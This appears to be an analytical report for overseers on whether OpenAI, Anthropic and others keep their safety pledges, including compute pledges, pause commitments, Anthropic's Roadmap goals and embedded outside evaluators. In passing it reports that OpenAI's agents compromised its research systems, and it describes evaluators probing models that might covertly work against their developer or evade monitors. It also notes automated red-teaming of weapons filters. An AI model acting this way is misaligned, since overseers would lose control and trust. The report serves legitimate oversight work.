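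In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

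OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. Two months later he described the pledge differently, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

That could be a larger amount, because OpenAI's computing power had grown since July 2023. It is also a much looser promise, because the original was for research on a specific unsolved problem, while "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway. The original was also ambiguous, because OpenAI had not specified how it would spread the computing power over the four years. It could have provided 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year.

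The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have kept the pledge. Outsiders would struggle to dispute that, because OpenAI has not published how much computing power goes to safety or what it counts as safety work. The best evidence against the company comes from former staff and anonymous sources. They were well placed to know what the team received, but some had left unhappy.

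An overseer should be especially careful with pledges of resources that the developer also needs for its products. A company gives up little by publishing a document it promised, but each processor that OpenAI gave to the safety team was one it couldn't use to train or run the models it sells. The pledge became harder to keep as demand for those models grew.

### Pledges to pause

In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It openly withdrew that promise in February 2026, in the revision that split its plans into firm commitments and revisable goals. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.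 Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, acknowledged that the pressure on the company's decisions had been real but did not believe it had made them unreasonable.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety policies that reduced their returns, so companies would discard the policies once they became inconvenient. Their prediction was more accurate than the promise, but Anthropic never announced a pause under the old policy, so nobody outside the company knows whether it would have paused if the condition had been met.

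OpenAI's 2025 framework instead allows it to adjust its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI must first establish that the change would not increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the ones on risk and relative safeguards. One reviewer thought that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" its pause commitments, and that Meta had also moved backwards.

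A company can weaken its written promise and still act cautiously. After the index came out, OpenAI paused some of its training twice and Anthropic delayed its next model. Neither step proves that the old promises were unnecessary, because the companies chose when to stop and for how long. But an overseer who had predicted from the new documents that neither company would ever slow down would have been wrong. Overseers can learn from the documents what a company feels bound to do, but they also need to watch what it does voluntarily.

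Withdrawn commitments are harder to find when the developer doesn't announce the change. OpenAI's rules for users once prohibited "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company removed those words in a rewrite it described as clearer. After reporters at *The Intercept* noticed, OpenAI explained that it still banned using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but wanted to allow some national security work. That policy may be reasonable, but OpenAI could have announced it before a reporter asked.

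This list includes only the silent withdrawals that somebody noticed. Zhu found that readers could not fully identify most material changes from companies' own accounts, which suggests that there are more. The list probably also leaves out many small promises that companies kept, because late and broken promises are more newsworthy than punctual ones. Counting its rows would therefore give an overseer a falsely precise measure of how often companies keep their promises.

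### Are capability goals met more reliably?

Developers also set dates for what their models will be able to do. In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

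OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met this goal. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. That fits a definition that includes human direction, but anyone who had pictured an intern working alone for days would have expected more. When OpenAI announced the goal, it did not publish a test that outsiders could use to decide whether it had succeeded.

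OpenAI's 2023 safety team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. The intern goal, by contrast, got sustained support, and OpenAI declared success on time. But building a useful research assistant in a year may simply have been easier than solving a problem that nobody knew how to solve. OpenAI was also already close enough to the intern to set a date eleven months away.

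Developers also delay product releases, which are easier to observe. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 but postponed it to July after business customers testing the model found problems with its reasoning and coding. Google later shelved the model. It released a cheaper one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on time.

Investors appear to punish late products. AI Central reported that Google's parent company lost about $225 billion in market value in one day on news of the Gemini delay and the departure of two prominent researchers. No one can tell how much of the fall the delay caused, but xAI faced no visible penalty of that kind when its safety framework was late.

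That difference in incentives is a good reason to expect developers to meet capability goals more often than safety goals, but the record doesn't establish that they do. A missed capability date can even be a sign that a safety promise is working, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests. Someone who scored the two kinds of goal separately would count that decision as a missed capability goal and might not record it under safety at all.

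A fair comparison would need a list of capability goals and a list of safety goals from the same developer, both written in advance, similar in difficulty and graded by someone outside the company. The lists would also have to be long. Suppose a developer met eight of ten capability goals and five of ten safety goals. Even if it were equally likely to meet either kind, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 35% of the time. No developer has published a matching pair of lists, but Anthropic's Roadmap lists dated safety goals and includes the company's own account of which it has met.

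## How has one published safety schedule fared?

Anthropic set the first eight goals for its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 February 2026, with target dates from April 2026 to July 2027. By 19 October, it had closed five of them and two more added in April. Seven results from one company are a small sample, but outsiders can follow them closely because Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reproduces the old wording of each goal, with the date of each change and the company's verdict.

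Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) requires the company to publish a Roadmap but does not bind it to meet the Roadmap's goals. The AI blogger thezvi read the whole policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An overseer can still use a plan if she knows how often the company carries out its plans.

| Goal as first set | First date | Stated confidence | What changed | Anthropic's verdict | What an outsider can confirm |
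|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Nothing | Complete by 2 April | Anthropic published goals and dates for two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there won't be one | 1 April 2026 | High | Nothing | Report finished 29 March; goal closed 5 May | The announcement, but not the report |
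| List what a highly secure research environment needs, with rough costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September; physical security left out | "Broadly achieved" in substance | The new date and the reason for it |
| Build a prototype of "provable inference", which ties each output to a specific model | 30 September 2026 | None given | Renamed "inference verification" | "Broadly achieved" in full | The new name |
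| Publish ambitious proposals for managing AI risks globally | 1 July 2026 | None given | Nothing | Fulfilled as of 8 July | The document, published 10 June |
| Match or beat outside bug hunters at getting past Claude's weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Nothing | Completed 6 October | The announced score, but not the findings behind it |
| Keep Claude's constitution public, check training data against it and test Claude's alignment | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Publication rule reworded in July | Retired 19 October, with part done less fully than intended | The constitution and the published test results |

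### Two easy goals

The goals due on 1 April were modest. The first required Anthropic to choose and start some security research projects. It chose a small trial of what its research systems would look like under extreme security, and a way to prove which model had produced a given output. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete "by April 2nd", so it met the deadline or missed it by a day.

The second goal was about customer data. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention" to protect sensitive information, but the policy makes misuse harder to detect. The company promised to write an internal report on the problem and, within six weeks of finishing it, either set a new public goal or announce that it wouldn't. It finished the report on 29 March. On 5 May it announced that it would not set a goal, because it had already begun a major project on data retention for certain future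 models and thought other internal processes would keep that project moving.

So Anthropic kept the promise as worded. But Anthropic had written about setting new Roadmap goals based on the analysis in the goal's opening lines, and a reader who stopped there would have expected a new goal. The project that took the place of a new goal may matter more than the report, but it has no public deadline.

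### The date that moved

On 2 April Anthropic set a deadline of 15 May for the first phase of the secure-environment project. Ten days before that deadline, it moved the date to 30 September, extending the phase from 43 days to 181. It said it had put the resources into "Leveling up across the board", its broader effort to harden its systems, because it expected a larger safety benefit there. Fortune (2026) later reported Anthropic's statement that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. This is consistent with the explanation, but both accounts come from the company.

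It's debatable whether the project was late. In February Anthropic had written only that each research project should answer its main open questions within six months, which gave this one until early October, counting from 2 April. Anthropic added the May deadline itself and then abandoned it. Interim deadlines give overseers early warning of trouble, so it would be a mistake to rate a developer that set one below a rival that named only a final date.

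In its October update, Anthropic reported building trial environments and running real workloads in them to see how much the restrictions slowed its staff. That went further than the list and rough costs due in the first phase. But Anthropic set aside physical security, which it had described as part of the wider project, in favour of other work. The update also gave no figure for the lost productivity.

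Anthropic's view of isolated networks also changed. In May it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. In October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", and Mathur reported that by the end of November the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The May and October statements may not conflict, because running a finished model in isolation may be much easier than isolating a whole research operation. Still, an overseer who had used the May forecast to rule out such measures until 2027 would have been too pessimistic.

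For the other project, Anthropic wanted to "sign" each output so that it could tell if an attacker had tampered with the model or swapped it for another. It reported a working prototype by the deadline, and said that it now signed all model output moving through its internal systems and that the signatures had caught one harmless fault. But Anthropic dropped "provable" from the project's name, explaining that several methods could give high assurance and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach. Against an attacker skilled enough to forge evidence, high assurance may be much weaker than proof. Outsiders would need a technical description of the prototype to judge whether it met the April definition.

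### The policy proposals

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, the document it counted towards the Roadmap's policy goal, on 10 June, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. That was three weeks before the goal was due. But the Roadmap's change log records the goal as complete on 8 July, a week after the due date, so an overseer who relied on the log would mark it late. Anthropic doesn't seem to have picked an unrelated document afterwards to meet the goal, since its *Policy on the AI Exponential* had introduced the framework as "a roadmap for governing increasingly capable systems".

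The framework's contents fit the goal fairly well. Anthropic had promised requirements that grow with the risk. The framework would apply to developers above certain levels of revenue or research spending whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. They would have to report major safety incidents within 15 days, and the government could block dangerous releases. The framework matches the word "globally" least well, because Anthropic (2026) wrote it "primarily with the US federal government in mind", while suggesting that many of its principles apply elsewhere.

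### Beating the bug hunters

Anthropic's red-teaming goal was to match all the outsiders it pays to find ways past the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It tested an automated system on eight questions from its bounty programme against three generations of filter, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal met 87 days early.

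This is the most informative verdict in the archive, because Anthropic wrote down the test in advance and then published a score. Overseers should still read the score with some care. The contests reuse the same eight questions against related filters, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate successes would be. The goal also covered chemical weapons, but Anthropic described the comparison only in terms of biological weapons.

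A system can also beat the best submission on a question while finding less than the bug hunters did collectively. If a hundred people each find a different way through a filter, the system might find one better way and miss most of theirs. Anthropic judged its own findings "more substantial in aggregate", the standard it had set in February. It plans to publish a fuller account, and an overseer could look there for how many different weaknesses each side found.

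### The goal Anthropic retired

In its goal on Claude's constitution, Anthropic promised to keep the public text current, check samples of its training data for serious conflicts with that text, and test Claude's behaviour before major releases, partly by interpretability (examining a model's internal workings). It also promised to check those tests on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. The deadline was 1 October, and Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October.

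Anthropic reported that it had kept the text current and used interpretability in all its recent safety documents. Its August Risk Report has sections on its alignment tests and on deliberately bad training, so outsiders can confirm that the company did some of this work. Anthropic admitted that it had not tested its safety arguments as extensively as it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. A later repeat found nothing either.

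A check that finds nothing may be unnecessary, or it may be unable to detect the problem. Anthropic had designed this one to catch conflicts that Claude could detect, so it could have missed subtler ones. The company could have planted known conflicts in a sample and counted how many the check found, much as it uses misbehaving models to test its alignment tests. It did not report doing so.

In July, Anthropic had also changed its rule on publishing the constitution. The rule originally gave it 90 days from relevant internal updates, and now gives it 90 days from deploying a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic revised the constitution on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 June, it would have to publish by 30 May on a plain reading of the old rule, and by 30 August under the new one. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it may always have meant the later date, but an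 overseer who had relied on the earlier one could wait three months longer.

Anthropic's stated confidence was a poor guide to which parts of this goal would succeed. It had only moderate confidence in the parts that depended on interpretability, but the interpretability work was delivered. It had high confidence in the other parts, which seem to include the extra testing that fell short. The automated red-teaming system, in which it had moderate confidence, was almost three months early. The two goals due on 1 April went to plan, as the company had been highly confident they would, but they were also the easiest.

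### Six out of seven, or three

How well Anthropic did depends on the rule for counting a goal as met.

| Rule | Goals met, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Anthropic reports that it delivered the substance | 6 |
| Delivered as first worded by the first date, giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt | 5 |
| The same, counting only clear cases | 3 |
| An outsider can inspect the finished work | 1 |

Under the most generous rule, only the constitution goal fails. Under the strict rule, only the data-retention report, the policy proposals and the red-teaming system clearly succeed. The launch of the research projects is unclear because of the single day, and inference verification because its definition changed. The secure environment missed its first date. Only the policy proposals are publicly available.

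Any one fact in this record changes the score by at most one goal. For instance, finding the June publication date raises the strict count from two to three. Switching from the strict rule to the generous one adds three goals, which raises the success rate from 43% to 86% without any new information about what Anthropic did.

The score also depends on which goals are counted. The sample includes the red-teaming goal because Anthropic finished it early, but excludes two others with the same January deadline because they are still open. Counting goals finished early but not those still open inflates the score. If an overseer counts only the six goals whose first deadlines had passed by 19 October, the strict score falls to two out of six. If she instead takes the full sample and leaves out the two goals Anthropic added in April, it rises to three out of five.

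Which count an overseer should use depends on what she needs to know. The six is the better guide to whether Anthropic usually ends up doing roughly what it announced. If she has to act on a particular date and needs the measure described, she should use the three, though she would be taking the company's word for two of them.

### Keeping the old wording

An outsider can do this arithmetic only because Anthropic kept the evidence. It made twelve dated entries in the Roadmap's log between 2 April and 19 October and gave reasons for most of them. Some entries are unflattering, such as the decision to postpone the secure-environment work.

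Overseers can also use the log to clear the company of suspicion. In May the heading above the research projects gave 15 September as one of the target dates, and in July Anthropic changed it to 30 September. An Anthropic log entry from 5 May, on the same page as the heading, already gave the later date. This supports the company's explanation that it was correcting a typing error, not quietly extending the target date by two weeks.

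Williams and Freund wrote that they hoped other companies would publish Roadmaps too. At other developers, the dated safety promises that have drawn attention are mostly single ones, such as xAI's deadline for revising its framework. If a company publishes eight goals and keeps the old wording, outsiders will see it miss some. An overseer who ranked developers by recorded misses would therefore favour those that had published least.

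### What the verdicts leave out

Anthropic's assessments of its own goals are more credible if it is willing to report failure, and some evidence suggests that it is. It admitted the shortfall on the constitution goal, and its policy page still displays a 2024 review in which it admitted finishing a round of model tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). But it responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between them from three months to six, and to the missed constitution goal by retiring it. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they also left the company with fewer commitments that it could miss.

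Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote in her foreword to the company's annual *Public Benefit Report* that it had made significant progress towards its charter, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" (Anthropic, 2026). The evidence that follows is again largely the company's own assessment. Outsiders may soon be able to check such claims, since six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

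Anthropic also redacts the public Roadmap, as it does its Risk Reports, so an outsider who grades a goal word by word may be working from an incomplete text. The complete version goes to the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a governance body that can request outside reviews of Risk Reports) and all full-time employees, but employees might be reluctant to dispute a false verdict in public.

The security goal for July 2027, to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements, will be the hardest to grade. thezvi noted that this goal came with many details, so the list was at least partly public, but a strong majority could mean 60% of the items or 90%. In October Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platforms. This makes the goal more ambitious without moving its date, but it also changes the total used to calculate the majority.

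Anthropic introduces this goal by observing that security depends on the weakest link. By that reasoning, a majority is the wrong measure, because if the company finished 24 of 30 improvements, an attacker could still use any of the six remaining gaps. An overseer would learn more from a list of the unfinished items, or from the result of an outside attempt to break in, than from the percentage completed.

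Some critics think the Roadmap's goals address the wrong danger, an objection that would stand even if Anthropic met every goal. The Roadmap includes measures that Anthropic expects to have mostly in place before AI can automate the work of top research teams. thezvi argued that these measures guard against theft, misuse and sabotage but not against the central risk of automated research, which is that capabilities might rise faster than anyone could control.

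### The goals still open

Five goals remain. A policy proposal on embedded evaluators is due on 15 December 2026. The "eyes on everything" monitoring is due on 1 January 2027, as is a system that investigates, with little or no human help, attempts to misuse Claude. Anthropic's paper on controlling the pace of AI development is due on 15 January, and the security improvements are due on 1 July. As of 24 November, the log had no entries after 19 October.

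The investigation goal is worded so that a partial success could count as meeting it. Anthropic believes it can build a system that investigates effectively, but it plans to start with possible cyberattacks on only some of its products. If it announces in January that the system works, an overseer should ask which products the system covers and how many of the attacks found by human investigators it also caught.

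Anthropic has reported other security work since October. At the end of November it announced that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur. An overseer can't tell how much this work advanced the July goal without knowing how serious the issues were and which were on the list. The company will also decide in January whether to begin training its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as willing to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". By that standard, the company could be satisfied even with a Roadmap goal unmet.

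*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) already outlines principles for legislation on both pending policy subjects. Anthropic could later count that essay towards its goals, as it did the June framework. An outline would not be enough for the December goal, because the company promised to explain how governments can support outside evaluators, including who pays them, what they can see and what protects their independence.

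## What became of the pledge to let outside evaluators in?

Anthropic had promised to let in embedded evaluators before its December proposal on how governments could support them. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that day that his company would do the same. Competing developers seldom make such similar promises at the same time, so overseers can make an unusually fair comparison of how the two companies deliver.

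### Two pledges on one day

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and named METR as an example. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlighted Amodei's reason, which was that Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

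He also said evaluators would get a desk, a badge, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could speak to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic editing them. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

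Altman replied on X that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He doesn't seem to have added any terms of his own. Most readers would have assumed he meant Amodei's terms, but OpenAI could later say he had agreed only to the general idea.

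### What each company delivered

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR 33 days after the pledge. OpenAI took 65 days to announce four pilot projects, one of them also with METR. The table compares the two companies' terms. Anthropic's come from CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Most of OpenAI's come from thezvi, who quoted the announcements at length, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

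| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR; SecureBio and Faculty on more limited terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| People | Six from METR | Six from Apollo; unclear for the others |
| Duration | Pledged as ongoing; no end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and records for each task; no internal Slack |
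| Choice of staff to interview | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo may talk freely only to pre-approved staff, and can ask for others |
| Power to publish | METR needs no approval | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information; evaluators may explain the effect on their conclusions |
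| Payment | METR takes none for its risk assessments | None for Transluce or METR; unclear for the others |
| Adherence to own commitments | Part of the pledged role; METR may report on Anthropic's practices | Not the subject of any pilot |

The entries on METR's pay are based on its general policy, which it states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers have given METR access and free use of their models, but it accepts no money for this work.

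In OpenAI's pilots, Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own monitors missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Goodfire will examine how models work internally during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

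The pilots improve on how OpenAI treated evaluators a few months earlier. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's (2026) report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, apart from the redactions and the ban on results about internal-only models. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which will help readers judge how much it could have missed.

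### How far the pilots fall short

Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". This statement is better evidence than a critic's opinion because Transluce had accepted the terms and wants a longer project with OpenAI next year.

The biggest gap for an overseer is that, as thezvi pointed out, none of the pilots tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. An evaluator could find that a training run went well without learning whether OpenAI had kept its promises about it. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

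The evaluators also face limits on talking to OpenAI's employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She also objected that none of the four could read the company's Slack messages, where they might learn what staff are worried about.

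A rough calculation shows why the approved list matters. Suppose twenty employees know about a serious problem, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an assessor in private. If the assessors can speak to all twenty, the chance that at least one will mention it is 88%. If only four of them are on the list, the chance is 34%. This assumes that the employees decide independently, and that OpenAI doesn't leave the most worried people off the list.

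Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. This rule protects readers from rumours. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An overseer would then know that information was missing, but probably not what it was.

It is also unclear how independent Goodfire is of OpenAI. thezvi cited a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that it had turned OpenAI down. thezvi thought the pilot looked like contract work. Goodfire could still find faults that OpenAI then fixes, and it plans to publish some of what it learns, but overseers shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check.

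### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI said it had tried to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments, and that norms for such work "have yet to be standardized". It described the four pilots as a first phase, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A spokesperson told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time.

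Security is a serious reason for caution. Anyone with access to unreleased models and training data is a target for thieves, and OpenAI's agents had compromised its research systems in July. But Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and had granted broader access a month earlier. Unless OpenAI's systems are much harder to open up safely, security explains only part of the difference in access.

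The industry does lack agreed norms, though OpenAI had some to start from. On 14 October, according to CNA, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

OpenAI may well be right that this is a first phase. It intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027, and it has agreed in principle to another METR review of its monitoring. Neither agreement is final, though, and OpenAI has not announced a date by which any evaluator will have employee-like access.

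### The three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation. He wrote that managers told him they were firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

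Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI gave a different account. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, it said it was "committed to embedding external assessors" and would announce details within weeks. It kept that promise, but the phrase "employee-like access" did not appear in it.

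Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Whichever is right, employees who think that talking to an assessor could get them fired are less likely to do it. If that fear halves each person's chance of speaking in the example above, the assessors' chance of hearing about the problem falls from 34% to about 19%.

Balesni also wrote that external auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why, since Altman had already publicly promised access. Balesni had a grievance when he wrote this, but the terms OpenAI later announced are consistent with his description. He and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR, but so far it has not done so and has signed a new agreement with METR. Korbak was unimpressed and called Altman's pledge an "awkward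 overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

### The same questions for Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to what the company pledged, but most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic. Two of OpenAI's outside evaluators published their own accounts of their terms. METR did not immediately respond when reporters asked about its access to Anthropic.

Anthropic had also promised in September not to control what evaluators published, but Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control in their negotiations. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The final terms match the pledge, but outside pressure may have helped.

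Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Reports differ on whether METR can see this material but not publish it, or can't see it at all. CNA first described these categories as grounds for redaction, but its fuller report called them "off limits". The difference matters because METR can object publicly when Anthropic removes a passage, but it can't describe the significance of a document it never saw.

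Two of these categories could also cover evidence about safety. A company's lawyers can often make an internal investigation legally privileged by running it themselves. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new kind of model can hide its reasoning may need to know how the model is built. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used either category to withhold safety evidence, but overseers would want METR to report how often the two categories limit its work.

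Anthropic chose METR, as OpenAI chose its four assessors. METR refuses payment, which gives it one less reason to please its hosts, but it still needs their cooperation to do its work. That dependence is part of what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) called "a lopsided power dynamic". A law could change that by requiring access. Amodei included embedded evaluators among the five elements he proposed for AI legislation in November.

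METR's team also has only six people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that large banks, Anthropic's own comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them. The additional staff Anthropic moved to safety and security in November outnumber METR's team by more than sixteen to one. Six people can investigate a few questions closely, so METR's silence on a subject may mean only that it didn't have time to look.

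Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is the only one in the top tier, and the others work under tighter restrictions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. An overseer who reads that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" should therefore check which tier the evaluator behind a finding is in.

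### The White House Accord

After the two pledges, but before either company had announced its arrangements, the US government set a lower standard. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises, which the president called "self-policing". The signatories called it "morally binding".

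The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outsider check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes the outsider as "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess whether controls are "operating as intended" and report to the board committee.

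None of the four layers involves employee-like access, a permanent presence in the company or a published report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government did not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company could comply by hiring a consultancy for a few weeks and showing the results only to its directors.

OpenAI said in November that its pilots supported its commitments under the Accord. thezvi thought that was plausible, but noticed that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's September pledge. Altman had similarly recast the company's 2023 pledge of computing power. A developer that makes two promises on the same subject can truthfully report on the easier one without mentioning the other.

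Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have moved more slowly. By early December, none seems to have publicly named an outside evaluator under the Accord or matched the September pledges. On 3 December they met US officials, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, and agreed to some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January, which is closer to a goal than a commitment.

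A developer could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract on 30 December. An overseer would learn more from knowing who the auditor is, what it may examine and whether it can publish its findings.

### Four ways to keep one pledge

Neither Amodei nor Altman set a test for whether he had kept his pledge. Whether each company has kept it therefore depends on how much of it an overseer thinks was essential.

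| What counts as keeping the pledge | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators have agreed to work inside the company | Yes | Yes |
| Their access resembles that of staff who do similar work | Yes, by Anthropic's account | No |
| The arrangement is ongoing | Apparently | Not yet |
| They have reported publicly on whether the company keeps its commitments | Apparently not yet | Not planned for the pilots |

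An overseer who estimated in September that there was an 80% chance of OpenAI "letting evaluators in" could say she was right. But if she had treated that 80% as the chance that someone would be checking OpenAI's commitments by the end of the year, she would have relied on something OpenAI has not delivered. She could have avoided the mistake by writing down what the evaluators had to be able to see, whom they could talk to and what they could publish, and estimating a separate probability for each.

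Anthropic's better result isn't strong evidence that it keeps its promises more reliably in general. Amodei wrote the proposal, so he could choose terms he thought his company could meet, and he described them in enough detail that a much weaker version would have been easy to recognise. Altman responded to someone else's plan within hours, and he may have meant what he wrote without knowing what his security staff and lawyers would accept. When one company hurriedly matches another's promise, an overseer should give the match less credit than the original until the second company publishes its own terms.

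### The reports to come

Transluce will probably finish first. Its six weeks began in early December and should end around mid-January. It can publish only on released models, so readers won't learn what it found in any model OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

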